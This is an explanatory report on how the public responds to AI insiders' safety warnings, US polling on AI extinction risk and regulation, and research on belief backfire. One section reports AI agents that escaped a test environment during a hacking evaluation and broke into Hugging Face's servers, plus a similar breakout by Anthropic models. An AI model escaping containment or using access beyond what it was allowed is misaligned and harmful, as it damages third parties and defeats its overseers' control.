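# How the public reacts to AI safety warnings from insiders, and when pressure on the critics backfires

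## What is an insider warning about AI, and what does it mean for a response to backfire?

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on the social network X that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many readers took the post as a warning, but others suspected it was an advertisement, especially after a senior colleague publicly agreed with him. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that many people read the colleague's message as either a blunder or "fear marketing", weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares on the stock market.

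Fear marketing, which some critics call "criti-hype", is the charge that a company or its staff advertise AI's power by warning of its dangers. AI researchers have been issuing warnings, and facing this charge, for years. The public's reaction to those warnings now matters to legislators and investors as well as to psychologists. Few studies have shown people a warning from an AI insider and measured their reactions, so much of the evidence comes from neighbouring subjects such as political persuasion, censorship and corporate scandals. The disputes and laws described below do come from AI.

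### Warnings, revelations and the forms they take

An insider disclosure is a public warning or revelation about an organisation by someone who works there or recently did. A revelation gives outsiders new facts, while a warning gives them a judgement that something is dangerous and may contain no new facts. William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, makes much the same distinction in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. He defines a "risk-related concern" as an argument that a system causes or could cause harm, and confidential information as anything nonpublic about the company. Coxon's post was almost entirely a warning. Gizmodo pointed out that he acknowledged he was revealing no hidden secrets about what the industry's leaders believe.

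The difference affects how an audience can respond. If an insider reveals a document, a journalist can ask to see it. Listeners can't yet check a forecast about 2030, so they have to rely on whether the speaker seems knowledgeable and honest.

The form of the warning also matters. A resignation post names its author and shows that they have just given up a job. An open letter has many signatories, and people can sign it who would not dare to post alone. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and colleagues, had thirteen signatories. Six stayed anonymous, and four of those six still worked at OpenAI. In a leak, the insider gives nonpublic material to a journalist and stays unnamed, so the audience has to judge the news outlet instead. Legislators can question an insider who testifies. A complaint to a regulator may stay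 confidential permanently, and it becomes an insider disclosure only when the public learns of it.

*Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, and *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) together give dates for most of the main episodes. These episodes include both disclosures and companies' moves against their critics.

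- **April–May 2024:** Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI and refuses to sign an exit agreement that would bar him from criticising it.
- **May 2024:** Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI safety team, resigns and posts that safety has lost out to "shiny products".
- **June 2024:** Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish the "right to warn" letter.
- **July 2024:** OpenAI insiders complain to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, about the company's secrecy agreements.
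- **September 2024:** Saunders (2024) tells a Senate committee that he resigned because he lost faith in OpenAI to decide responsibly by itself.
- **2025:** OpenAI serves subpoenas on outside groups that have criticised it.
- **January 2026:** OpenAI dismisses a safety executive who had objected to a product launch; the company alleges sex discrimination, which she denies.
- **February 2026:** Mrinank Sharma leaves Anthropic's safeguards team with a warning that "the world is in peril".
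- **July 2026:** OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face incident, and a week later AI workers publish an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier".
- **September 2026:** Coxon resigns from Anthropic.
- **Around 1 October 2026:** OpenAI fires three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

Only some of these people were in conflict with their employers. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that senior executives signed it along with their staff. People inclined to see AI warnings as fear marketing will find such a letter more suspicious than a resignation, while those inclined to trust institutions may find it more impressive.

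### The Hugging Face incident

One event on the list was a security breach rather than a warning. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a closed test environment onto the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a test of their hacking ability and went looking for material to help them with it. Hugging Face had reported the break-in the week before and blamed an autonomous AI system, without knowing whose it was (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Because the victim described the attack before OpenAI admitted responsibility, it is hard to dismiss the incident as a stunt by OpenAI.

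About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had broken out of testing and into real computer systems, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Anyone who encountered an insider's warning after July 2026 may therefore have already heard about AI systems escaping their controls. If public worry rose that autumn, the break-ins could explain the rise as easily as any researcher's post, and a single poll taken afterward cannot separate the two effects.

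### Why a safety dissenter is usually not a whistleblower in law

Headline writers tend to call all these people whistleblowers, as Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) did with Coxon. American law uses the word more narrowly. Whistleblower statutes generally require a report about a specified category of misconduct, according to *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the US House of Representatives' Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds, and technology workers have no statute of their own. A safety dissenter typically complains that the company is doing something legal but far too dangerous. The signatories of the 2024 letter wrote that ordinary protections focus on illegal activity, and that no rule yet covered many of the risks that worried them.

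Suppose an OpenAI employee had foreseen the Hugging Face break-in and warned a government body. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which argues for stronger protections, concludes that it is unclear whether existing law would have protected that employee from being fired.

Legislators have started to fill the gap. California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of lawbreaking, but a state AI law of September 2025, known as SB 53, extends protection to certain warnings about catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that the danger must involve more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident of a few listed kinds, and that only employees whose work involves managing such risks can invoke the rule. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower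 Protection Act* (2025), still only a bill in August 2026, sets no minimum number of casualties. Under the bill, any failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" from AI to public safety, public health or national security would count as a violation.

Both texts also protect only disclosures to certain recipients. The California provision, as FindLaw reproduces it, lists the state attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with power to investigate. The Senate bill adds members of Congress. Neither lists the press or the public. The bill would therefore protect testimony and regulatory complaints, but neither text would protect a resignation post on X, which may reach a hundred million people.

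When an insider reports a violation, a court or agency can decide whether the company broke the rule, but none will rule on whether AI is going to kill everyone. People who hear that claim from an insider have to judge it for themselves before the facts are known.

### From hearing a warning to supporting a policy

A warning has to go through at least five steps before it has any political effect. A person has to hear it, judge the speaker, change a belief, care about the result and support some policy because of it. Psychologists who study persuasion have long divided the process in roughly this way, though they didn't devise the scheme for AI.

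**Hearing.** Lichtenberg reports 6.1 million views for Leike's post in 2024, about a million for Sharma's in its first 48 hours, and more than 100 million within days for Coxon's. Lichtenberg calls Leike's post "nearly identical" to Coxon's and attributes the difference in views mostly to timing, since by September 2026 Americans were already angry about data centres and electricity prices. Lichtenberg also uses Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim comes to seem plausible because people keep running into it. Cascades can spread true claims as readily as false ones. Audience size is therefore evidence about hearing, the first step, but very little evidence about the other four.

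Source credibility is how far an audience thinks a speaker knows the truth and is willing to tell it. Audiences usually accept that insiders are knowledgeable. Their willingness to tell the truth is easier to doubt, because insiders often hold shares in the company whose product they describe as immensely powerful. Critics who accuse insiders of fear marketing are disputing only this willingness. They can accept that a researcher understands the technology perfectly and still think the researcher is selling it.

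A person's **prior belief** is what they thought about AI risk before hearing the warning, and even a credible speaker may not change it. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and well-known critic of the industry, considers AI-enabled cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks, but according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills all humans. He objects to the claim itself, so his objection would stand however trustworthy Coxon was. Other people resist for worse reasons, such as **motivated reasoning**, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome and can as easily lead someone to accept a warning as to reject one.

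The people a warning might most plausibly sway are the undecided, who have no firm view on AI risk. They are hard to identify. A pollster can count people who answer "don't know", people who choose the middle of a scale, or people who say they are unsure of their answer, but these methods pick out different people. For example, someone who answers "somewhat concerned" may have held that opinion firmly for years.

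Believing a warning is different from caring about it. Axios observes that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with those odds of crashing. The same number can alarm one listener and leave another unconcerned. Someone may also accept the figure but remain occupied with everyday concerns such as the power bill.

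**Supporting a policy** is separate from belief and concern, since people who share both can still disagree about what to do. Coxon and Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic colleague who backed him, are an example. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, says Anthropic has no plan yet for making superintelligence safe, and believes the company is trying its best. Coxon concluded that he should leave, while Hubinger, with apparently similar beliefs, had not left.

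Ordinary voters can also use another shortcut, the party cue, which is a signal from a party's leaders or media about which side to take. A voter who follows one can reach a position on a policy without going through the earlier steps. Demanding action also doesn't prove that someone believes a warning. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called for a halt to Anthropic's share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims, but a person could want that while thinking the claims were nonsense.

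A warning can reach a large audience and still have a small effect. If half the people drop out at each of the five steps, for example, about 3% complete them all. The real fractions are unknown and the steps do not always come in order, but a study that measures only one step should not be read as a study of the others.

### Two meanings of "backfire"

A belief backfire happens when a message moves people away from the view it argues for. For example, a reader who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% might read an insider's resignation post, decide it is a sales pitch, and lower the estimate to 5%. If the estimate had stayed at 10%, the warning would have failed but not backfired, even if the reader came to dislike the author.

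A suppression backfire happens when an attempt to silence or punish a critic makes more people notice or believe the criticism. OpenAI's exit agreements are a small example. The company had threatened to take away departing employees' shares unless they promised not to disparage it. Kokotajlo refused, and later said publicly what he had put at risk by refusing. Within about a week, according to AIWI, the story had gone viral and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disowned the threat.

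Belief backfire damages the cause of the person giving the warning, while suppression backfire advances it at the expense of whoever tried to silence that person. A company's reply can complicate this, because it can also cause belief backfire. If a firm insists that its models are safe and readers come away more worried, the firm has hurt its own cause without silencing anyone.

Suppression backfire also depends on how an act looks. After OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October 2026, Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026) quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The campaigner's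 reaction is a case of perceived intimidation, an audience's judgement that an organisation is trying to frighten a critic. Even if it is mistaken, this judgement can change what people think of the critic.

Pressure on a critic might backfire in two ways. One is reactance, the urge to restore a freedom, such as hearing a message, when someone threatens it. The other is inference. If companies are more likely to punish critics who are right than critics who are wrong, then news of a punishment is some evidence that the critic is right. The strength of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the news if the critic's claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If the ratio is 1, the news should not change anyone's belief in the claim.

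Researchers can test for belief backfire with an experiment. They show a message to one randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare the answers. If 40% of the people who saw nothing are worried about AI, but only 35% of those who read the warning are, the message has probably backfired, provided the groups are large enough to rule out chance. Suppression backfire is harder to establish outside the laboratory, because no one can observe what would have happened in October 2026 without the firings. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reported that twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman afterwards asking him to protect whistleblowers. The letter is evidence of attention, but it doesn't show whether any of the twenty believed the researchers' warnings more because of the firings.

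The known cases are also a lopsided sample, because a collection of famous suppression backfires would include Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, but leave out everyone who signed. The agreement forbade signers even to mention that it existed, and AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed before Kokotajlo's refusal became public.

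## What did Americans already believe about AI risk, and how far do the parties differ?

Well before Coxon resigned, many Americans already thought AI might kill everyone, but few treated it as a leading political issue. The Argument, an online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, weeks before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI would likely cause human extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't list AI as a top issue, so only about 2% both thought it likely and listed AI.

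That quarter of the electorate already accepts that AI could kill everyone, so an insider who warns them of this can only change how much they care. The polls below all concern AI, but they measured what people thought about AI, companies and politicians, and almost none measured how people responded to an insider.

### How many people worry about extinction?

The share of Americans concerned that AI will end the human race has changed little over three years of new models and public warnings. The polling firm YouGov has asked the same question about this since 2023. In April of that year, 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023). The figure was 43% that November in a sample of 1,989 (YouGov, 2023), and 45% in a poll of 1,099 adult citizens that ended on 2 April 2026 (YouGov, 2026).

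Polls from September 2026 produced much higher numbers. Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico on 13–15 September, days after Coxon's post. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said AI was almost certain to destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% moderate. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) adds that 22% saw a very small risk or none. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

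The difference between 45% in spring and 73% in September may partly reflect a frightening summer, but the two polls also differed in wording and method. YouGov asked whether AI *will* end the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems *could potentially* threaten survival, which is far easier to agree with. YouGov used a web form with a "not sure" box, which 18% of respondents ticked. Quinnipiac's interviewers read out four levels of concern by telephone, so people without a view had to say so unprompted, and only about 2% did.

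The missing "unsure" option cannot explain the whole difference. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned, still about twenty points below Quinnipiac's figure. Wording, interview method and the events of the summer must explain the rest, but there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

| Poll (2026) | What people were judging | Worried or see a risk | Not worried, or see little risk | Neither answer |
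|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, spring | AI ending the human race | 45% | 38% | 18% |
| Politico, September | AI destroying humanity (at least a moderate risk) | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% | 25% | 2% |

People can also be "concerned" about an outcome they think is unlikely. This is probably why The Argument found only 27% calling extinction likely, while other pollsters found far more people worried about it. The share is lower still when people choose among several dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 people to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction, and 16% picked AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 34% for climate change.

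### How many are undecided?

Americans can be roughly divided into the convinced, the sceptical and the undecided if the categories are kept strict. Between a quarter and somewhat over a third look convinced. In The Argument's poll, 27% call extinction likely, and in Politico's, 37% see at least a significant risk. Between 22% and 38% are sceptical, depending on whether that means seeing almost no risk or not being concerned. About 15 to 18% of adults are undecided, counting only those who gave no opinion. Including the people who told Politico's pollster that the risk was moderate raises that share to about 40%, though some of them no doubt hold that view firmly. None of these questions measured how sure people were, which would have helped to separate the undecided from those who firmly believe the risk is moderate.

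When a poll on AI offers a middle option, half the sample can choose it. Gallup (2026) lets people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% said so, while 39% thought it does more harm and about 9% thought it does more good. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March, offered no such option, and 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, while 34% expected more good than harm. A campaigner could quote Quinnipiac to show that the country has turned against AI, and a company could quote Gallup to show that most people see both sides, though many people would give the majority answer to both questions.

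People are least sure about particular policies. In YouGov's spring survey, 11% were unsure whether AI should be regulated more or less, but 30% had no answer when asked whether the federal government should block states from passing their own AI laws. So someone can be convinced that AI is dangerous without having decided which policies to support.

### Did the summer of 2026 change minds?

Quinnipiac asked its question about harm and good in March 2026 and again in September, after the summer's incidents and warnings. The share expecting more harm than good was 55% in March and 53% in September. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times.

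If the September poll had a margin of error similar to March's 3.3 points, the true change could be anywhere from a fall of nearly seven points to a rise of nearly three, so a large net shift towards pessimism about daily life is unlikely. The bigger rise in pessimism came earlier, before most Americans could have heard of Coxon. Quinnipiac's figure rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% the following year. Gallup's also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, but that only returned it to about its 2023 level.

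These results don't show that the warnings failed. The question is about day-to-day life, and someone who has just read that AI may kill everyone by 2030 can still find it handy for writing letters. Worry about risk may have changed even though views of AI's everyday effects did not. YouGov, which polled with The Economist on 18–21 September, headlined its results *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). Quinnipiac found 38% "very concerned" in both March and September, but those figures can't show whether worry rose, because the March question was about AI in general (80% were concerned) and the September question was about human survival.

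A total can also stay flat when people change their minds in opposite directions. If 8% of Americans had come to expect more harm after the break-ins, and 10% had come to expect more good because AI had begun to help them at work, Quinnipiac would have recorded the same two-point fall that it did.

We also can't identify a single cause by comparing a poll taken in March with one taken in September. Between the two came the break-ins, Coxon's resignation, and an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling on the leading companies to slow down together. Landymore notes that Elon Musk and Sam Altman both endorsed that idea. Any of these events could have raised alarm while something else lowered it. Opinion might even have improved over the summer if nobody had warned of anything. And by late September there can't have been many Americans left who had heard nothing about AI danger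 and could have served as a comparison group.

### Concern by party

Democrats and Republicans differ more on whether they are very worried about AI than on whether they are worried at all. University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that nearly the same share of each group saw AI as at least somewhat risky for society, with 85.2% of Democrats, 84.2% of Republicans and 86.8% of independents. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned about AI, an 11-point gap, while 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned, a 21-point gap. In the September Economist/YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious.

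Intense worry about human extinction from AI is found in both parties. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity. The 17% who thought it almost certain, whose views most closely resemble an insider's warning, were evenly split between Harris and Trump voters.

The parties differ more on the pace of AI development. In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago on 24–28 September, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

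YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* finds growing worry about extinction on the left. But liberals are not the same group as Democrats, many of whom call themselves moderate.

In August 2025, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats named AI among the most likely causes of extinction. The gap may mean little, since subsamples of a few hundred people can differ by six points by chance. Also, 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, which left them fewer for AI, compared with 12% of Republicans.

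### Trust in AI companies

Few Americans in any group trust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% had no trust at all in them, 29% had "not so much", and 24% had some or a lot. CBS News (2026) found in May that 78% thought AI companies were encouraging the technology's use to give themselves more power, although 71% also thought they were trying to advance science and medicine. Gallup reports that people have become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly.

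Despite this distrust, most people did not dismiss the industry's warnings as fear marketing. About half of those in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the warnings were meant to make AI products look more powerful or important. Combined with Quinnipiac's result, this implies that at least roughly a quarter of Americans distrust AI leaders but think their warnings are sincere, because too few people trust AI leaders to account for the half who believe them sincere. This estimate is approximate because it combines two separate samples. Politico's question was also about AI leaders, and people may respond differently to a researcher who has resigned or an academic scientist.

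The nearest measure that compares the parties over time is about AI itself rather than the companies. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, Democrats had fallen to 44% and Republicans had risen to 56%, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026). This was the largest partisan change in any of these polls, but the overall figure hardly moved and stood at 46%.

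The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican who promotes AI between those two surveys. Some people's answers probably depended partly on who was in charge, but the survey does not establish that.

### Support for regulation

Majorities in both parties want more regulation. In a six-day Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government rules for AI, according to *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026) by the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒. That 19-point gap compares with only five points in the Rutgers survey, where 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted AI strictly regulated. Earlier in the year, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans said the government had done too little.

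In Quinnipiac polls, the share of Americans who said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. It is harder to tell whether the parties have moved further apart since 2023, because pollsters word their questions about regulation so differently that polls taken within two months of each other can show party gaps of five points and 19 points.

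Pausing AI is more contentious than regulating it, and support for a pause depends on the alternatives offered. When Politico asked respondents to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would apparently accept a slowdown, so Politico's result doesn't show that nearly half of Americans want AI stopped.

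### Approval of politicians

The parties disagree most sharply when a question names Donald Trump. *Trump and AI* (2026), a one-page summary of an online poll with no named sponsor, allows a direct comparison because the same 1,007 likely voters answered every question on 15–16 September. When asked whether safety or innovation should come first in AI, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans chose safety, a gap of seven points. The gap was 36 points on Trump's handling of AI policy, which 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approved of.

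Even so, 42% of the Republicans were not sure whether they approved of Trump's AI policy, more than the share who approved. Only 2% of all voters were unsure about his performance as president, so many of his supporters had evidently formed a view of him but not of his AI policy.

The "not sure" option also matters for ratings of Trump on AI. In that poll, 19% of likely voters approved of him on AI and 52% disapproved. AP-NORC found that 31% of adults approved, and Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 67% disapproved, which leaves almost nobody undecided.

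Neither party has a clear advantage on AI. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, Democrats led by 51% to 46%. By mid-September, Republicans led by 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll, according to *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026). Both leads were within the margin of error. Many people rejected both parties when polls gave them that option. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% said they trusted neither, and Pew Research Center (2026) found in July that 51% agreed with neither party's AI policies.

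There is little trend to report in Trump's own rating on AI, but distrust of government predates his second term. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 63% of voters doubt the federal government can regulate AI properly, a share that has been largely steady since 2023.

| Subject | Poll (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
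| Concern: AI at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% | 1 |
| Concern: at least a moderate risk AI destroys humanity* | Politico, September | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Concern: AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Trust: AI will act in the public interest | Rutgers University, August | 44% | 56% | 12 |
| Regulation: AI should have strict rules | Rutgers University, August | 62% | 57% | 5 |
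| Regulation: stricter government rules | Reuters/Ipsos, October | 80% | 61% | 19 |
| Approval: Trump's handling of AI policy | *Trump and AI*, September | 4% | 40% | 36 |

*Harris and Trump voters in 2024, instead of Democrats and Republicans.

### What party leaders were telling their supporters

Trump gave Republicans a fairly clear party cue in autumn 2026. He opposed slowing AI down because he said it would give China an advantage, and in mid-September he was raging online against "doomers", as Rothschild puts it. Around the start of October he softened this a little, announcing that several large developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. There was no stated penalty for ignoring them. Other Republicans sent different signals. Steve Bannon, a prominent Trump ally, wanted the federal government to act on AI, as did Senator Bernie Sanders, who is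 far to Bannon's left.

Democratic voters had less guidance from their party. Rothschild describes Democratic politicians as stressing the urgency of the issue without a shared plan. The clearest calls for a slowdown came from Amodei, Altman and Musk, who run AI companies and do not speak for either party.

Many Republicans had not adopted Trump's position. His voters favoured a pause over continued development by 44% to 40%, and a third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said his administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough. His position may still have reduced Republican support for a pause, which might otherwise have matched the 58% among Harris voters.

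Some of the difference may have nothing to do with Trump. Perez and Dutta (2025) analysed the British Social Attitudes survey and found that people with right-wing views were more inclined to see the benefits of AI across a range of applications. The questions covered particular uses of AI, not extinction, so the comparison is loose. But British voters don't follow Trump's lead, and the pattern suggests that people on the right may view AI more favourably for other reasons, such as a general dislike of regulating business.

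## Do people reject warnings that contradict what they already believe?

Most people who read evidence against their opinion shift slightly towards that evidence, often while complaining that it is poor. Belief backfire, where the evidence strengthens their original opinion, may happen occasionally, but researchers who looked for it in large experiments hardly ever found it. The experiments covered subjects such as the death penalty, gun control and the Iraq war. None tested a warning about AI, so applying the results to AI insiders is an inference.

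The idea that contradicting people only hardens their opinions became popular for understandable reasons. Experiments going back to the 1970s show that people judge unwelcome evidence more harshly than welcome evidence, and that finding has held up. People who scoff at a piece of evidence don't always ignore it, though it is easy to assume they do.

### The death penalty experiment

In 1979 the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper published the best-known experiment on motivated reasoning. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one concluding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study compared murder rates in neighbouring states, and the other compared rates before and after a change in the law.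 The researchers varied which method supported which conclusion, so that neither conclusion always came with the better method.

The students rated the quality of each study from −8 to 8. On average, supporters of the death penalty gave 1.5 to the study that agreed with them and −1.6 to the other. Opponents gave −0.3 to the study on their side and −2.1 to the one against them. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. After reading the same material, supporters reported becoming 1.5 points more favourable to the death penalty and opponents 1.7 points less favourable, so the two sides seemed to have moved apart.

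Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, accept that the students judged the studies with bias but doubt that their opinions moved further apart. The students were asked how their opinions had changed, which people may not know, rather than being asked the same question before and after reading. Everyone also read both studies, so there was no comparison group. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) ran four follow-up studies and again found polarisation on the death penalty when people reported their own change. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that measured opinions before and after has found polarisation.

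When the pair repeated the experiment online with 118 people, supporters reported moving 2.6 points in favour and opponents 3.1 points against, even more than the Stanford students had. But the pair also randomly assigned other participants different mixtures of evidence, and in those comparisons both sides moved towards the evidence they had read. People can evidently report that an article has hardened their views when it has not. Someone who replies to a resignation post that it has made them less worried about AI may be similarly mistaken.

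### How people argue with what they read

Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, studied how people respond to arguments they dislike. They ran two experiments on gun control and affirmative action, with 126 and 136 students at Stony Brook University in New York. They took the arguments from real campaign groups and parties because they suspected that earlier experiments had used material too dull to provoke a reaction. They also told the students to be even-handed because the students would have to explain the issue to others afterwards.

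In one task, students rated the strength of eight arguments, four on each side. Those who knew most about politics or felt most strongly gave higher marks to arguments they agreed with, despite the instructions. They also spent four to seven seconds (25 to 50%) longer on each argument they disagreed with. Students in the second experiment listed their thoughts, which showed that they used the extra time to find fault. Unwelcome arguments prompted more thoughts than welcome ones, and nearly all the thoughts about unwelcome arguments were criticisms. The students who knew least about politics showed little or no bias in their ratings.

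In another task, students chose eight of sixteen hidden arguments to read, each labelled with its source. The most knowledgeable third of students chose 70 to 75% of their arguments from groups they agreed with. A well-informed opponent of gun control typically opened six arguments from the National Rifle Association or the Republican Party and two from the other side.

Unlike Lord and his colleagues, Taber and Lodge asked students the same questions about the issue before and after each task, and they still found polarisation. After rating arguments about affirmative action, for example, the most knowledgeable third held views that were about 27% more extreme than before. This is better evidence than self-reported change, but it doesn't establish that unwelcome arguments backfired. Every student saw arguments, so the experiments can't show what would have happened to students who spent the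 same time thinking about the issue without reading any. And a student who opens six arguments on one side and two on the other may become more extreme simply because the six were persuasive.

### Who counts as an expert?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues studied how people judge experts. They described scientists with excellent credentials and gave different participants opposite accounts of what the same scientist had concluded about climate change, nuclear waste or concealed handguns. Participants were much more likely to call the scientist a trustworthy expert if people with their own cultural outlook tended to share the conclusion. On this evidence, telling people to listen to the experts may not resolve a disagreement, because each side can believe it is already doing so.

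Kahan's theory also predicts that announcing a scientific consensus will divide the public further, because each group will listen only to the experts it likes. Van der Linden (2017), in *Gateway Illusion or Cultural Cognition Confusion?*, replies that this prediction has mostly failed, though he was defending his own research against Kahan's criticism. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, also reports that people who learn of the scientific consensus on climate change become more likely to say that humans are causing it. People may be biased in how they rate experts and still be somewhat influenced by them.

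An AI insider has the same problem being recognized as an expert, and the company they criticize employs experts too. Kahan's participants judged strangers on paper, and those strangers, unlike some AI insiders, had not been accused of advertising a product.

### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

*When Corrections Fail* (2010), by Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler, made the phrase "backfire effect" famous. Nyhan and Reifler tested whether newspapers could correct false beliefs by reporting the facts. In their first experiment, run in autumn 2005, 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock news report of a speech by President George W. Bush. Bush's words could suggest that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction before the American invasion. Some students read a version that also described an official report finding no stockpiles and no active weapons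 programme. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed that Iraq had had such weapons and had hidden or destroyed them.

The correction's effect depended on the reader's politics, and the more conservative students became more convinced that the weapons existed. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who argue hard against unwelcome information can end up with more reasons for their original view than they started with. Taber and Lodge's students seemed to be doing this with their long lists of criticisms.

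The evidence for backfire was thin. Only about thirty students in that first experiment, a quarter of the total, placed themselves right of centre. By Nyhan's later count, a correction backfired in two of the pair's five experiments. Nyhan says the findings do not show that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs survive, although many people read the study that way.

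Two other political scientists, Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter, then looked for the effect on a much larger scale. According to Guess and Coppock, Wood and Porter ran 36 versions of the original design on a range of issues and found backfire in only one, which chance alone can easily produce in that many tests. Wood and Porter told Poynter (2016), an American journalism institute, that people across the political spectrum generally moved at least some of the way towards the facts. They did find a trace of motivated reasoning, in that people were especially happy to accept a correction that contradicted the other side.

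Nyhan now calls backfire, his and Reifler's best-known finding, "extremely rare in practice". In a further test they ran with Wood and Porter, correcting a statement by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, whichever candidate they supported.

Even if corrections work at first, Nyhan argues that many false beliefs last for years partly because the effects fade. After Barack Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he had been born in the United States, but by 2012 the share who did had returned to its earlier level. Politicians and friendly media also keep repeating false claims long after the corrections have left the news.

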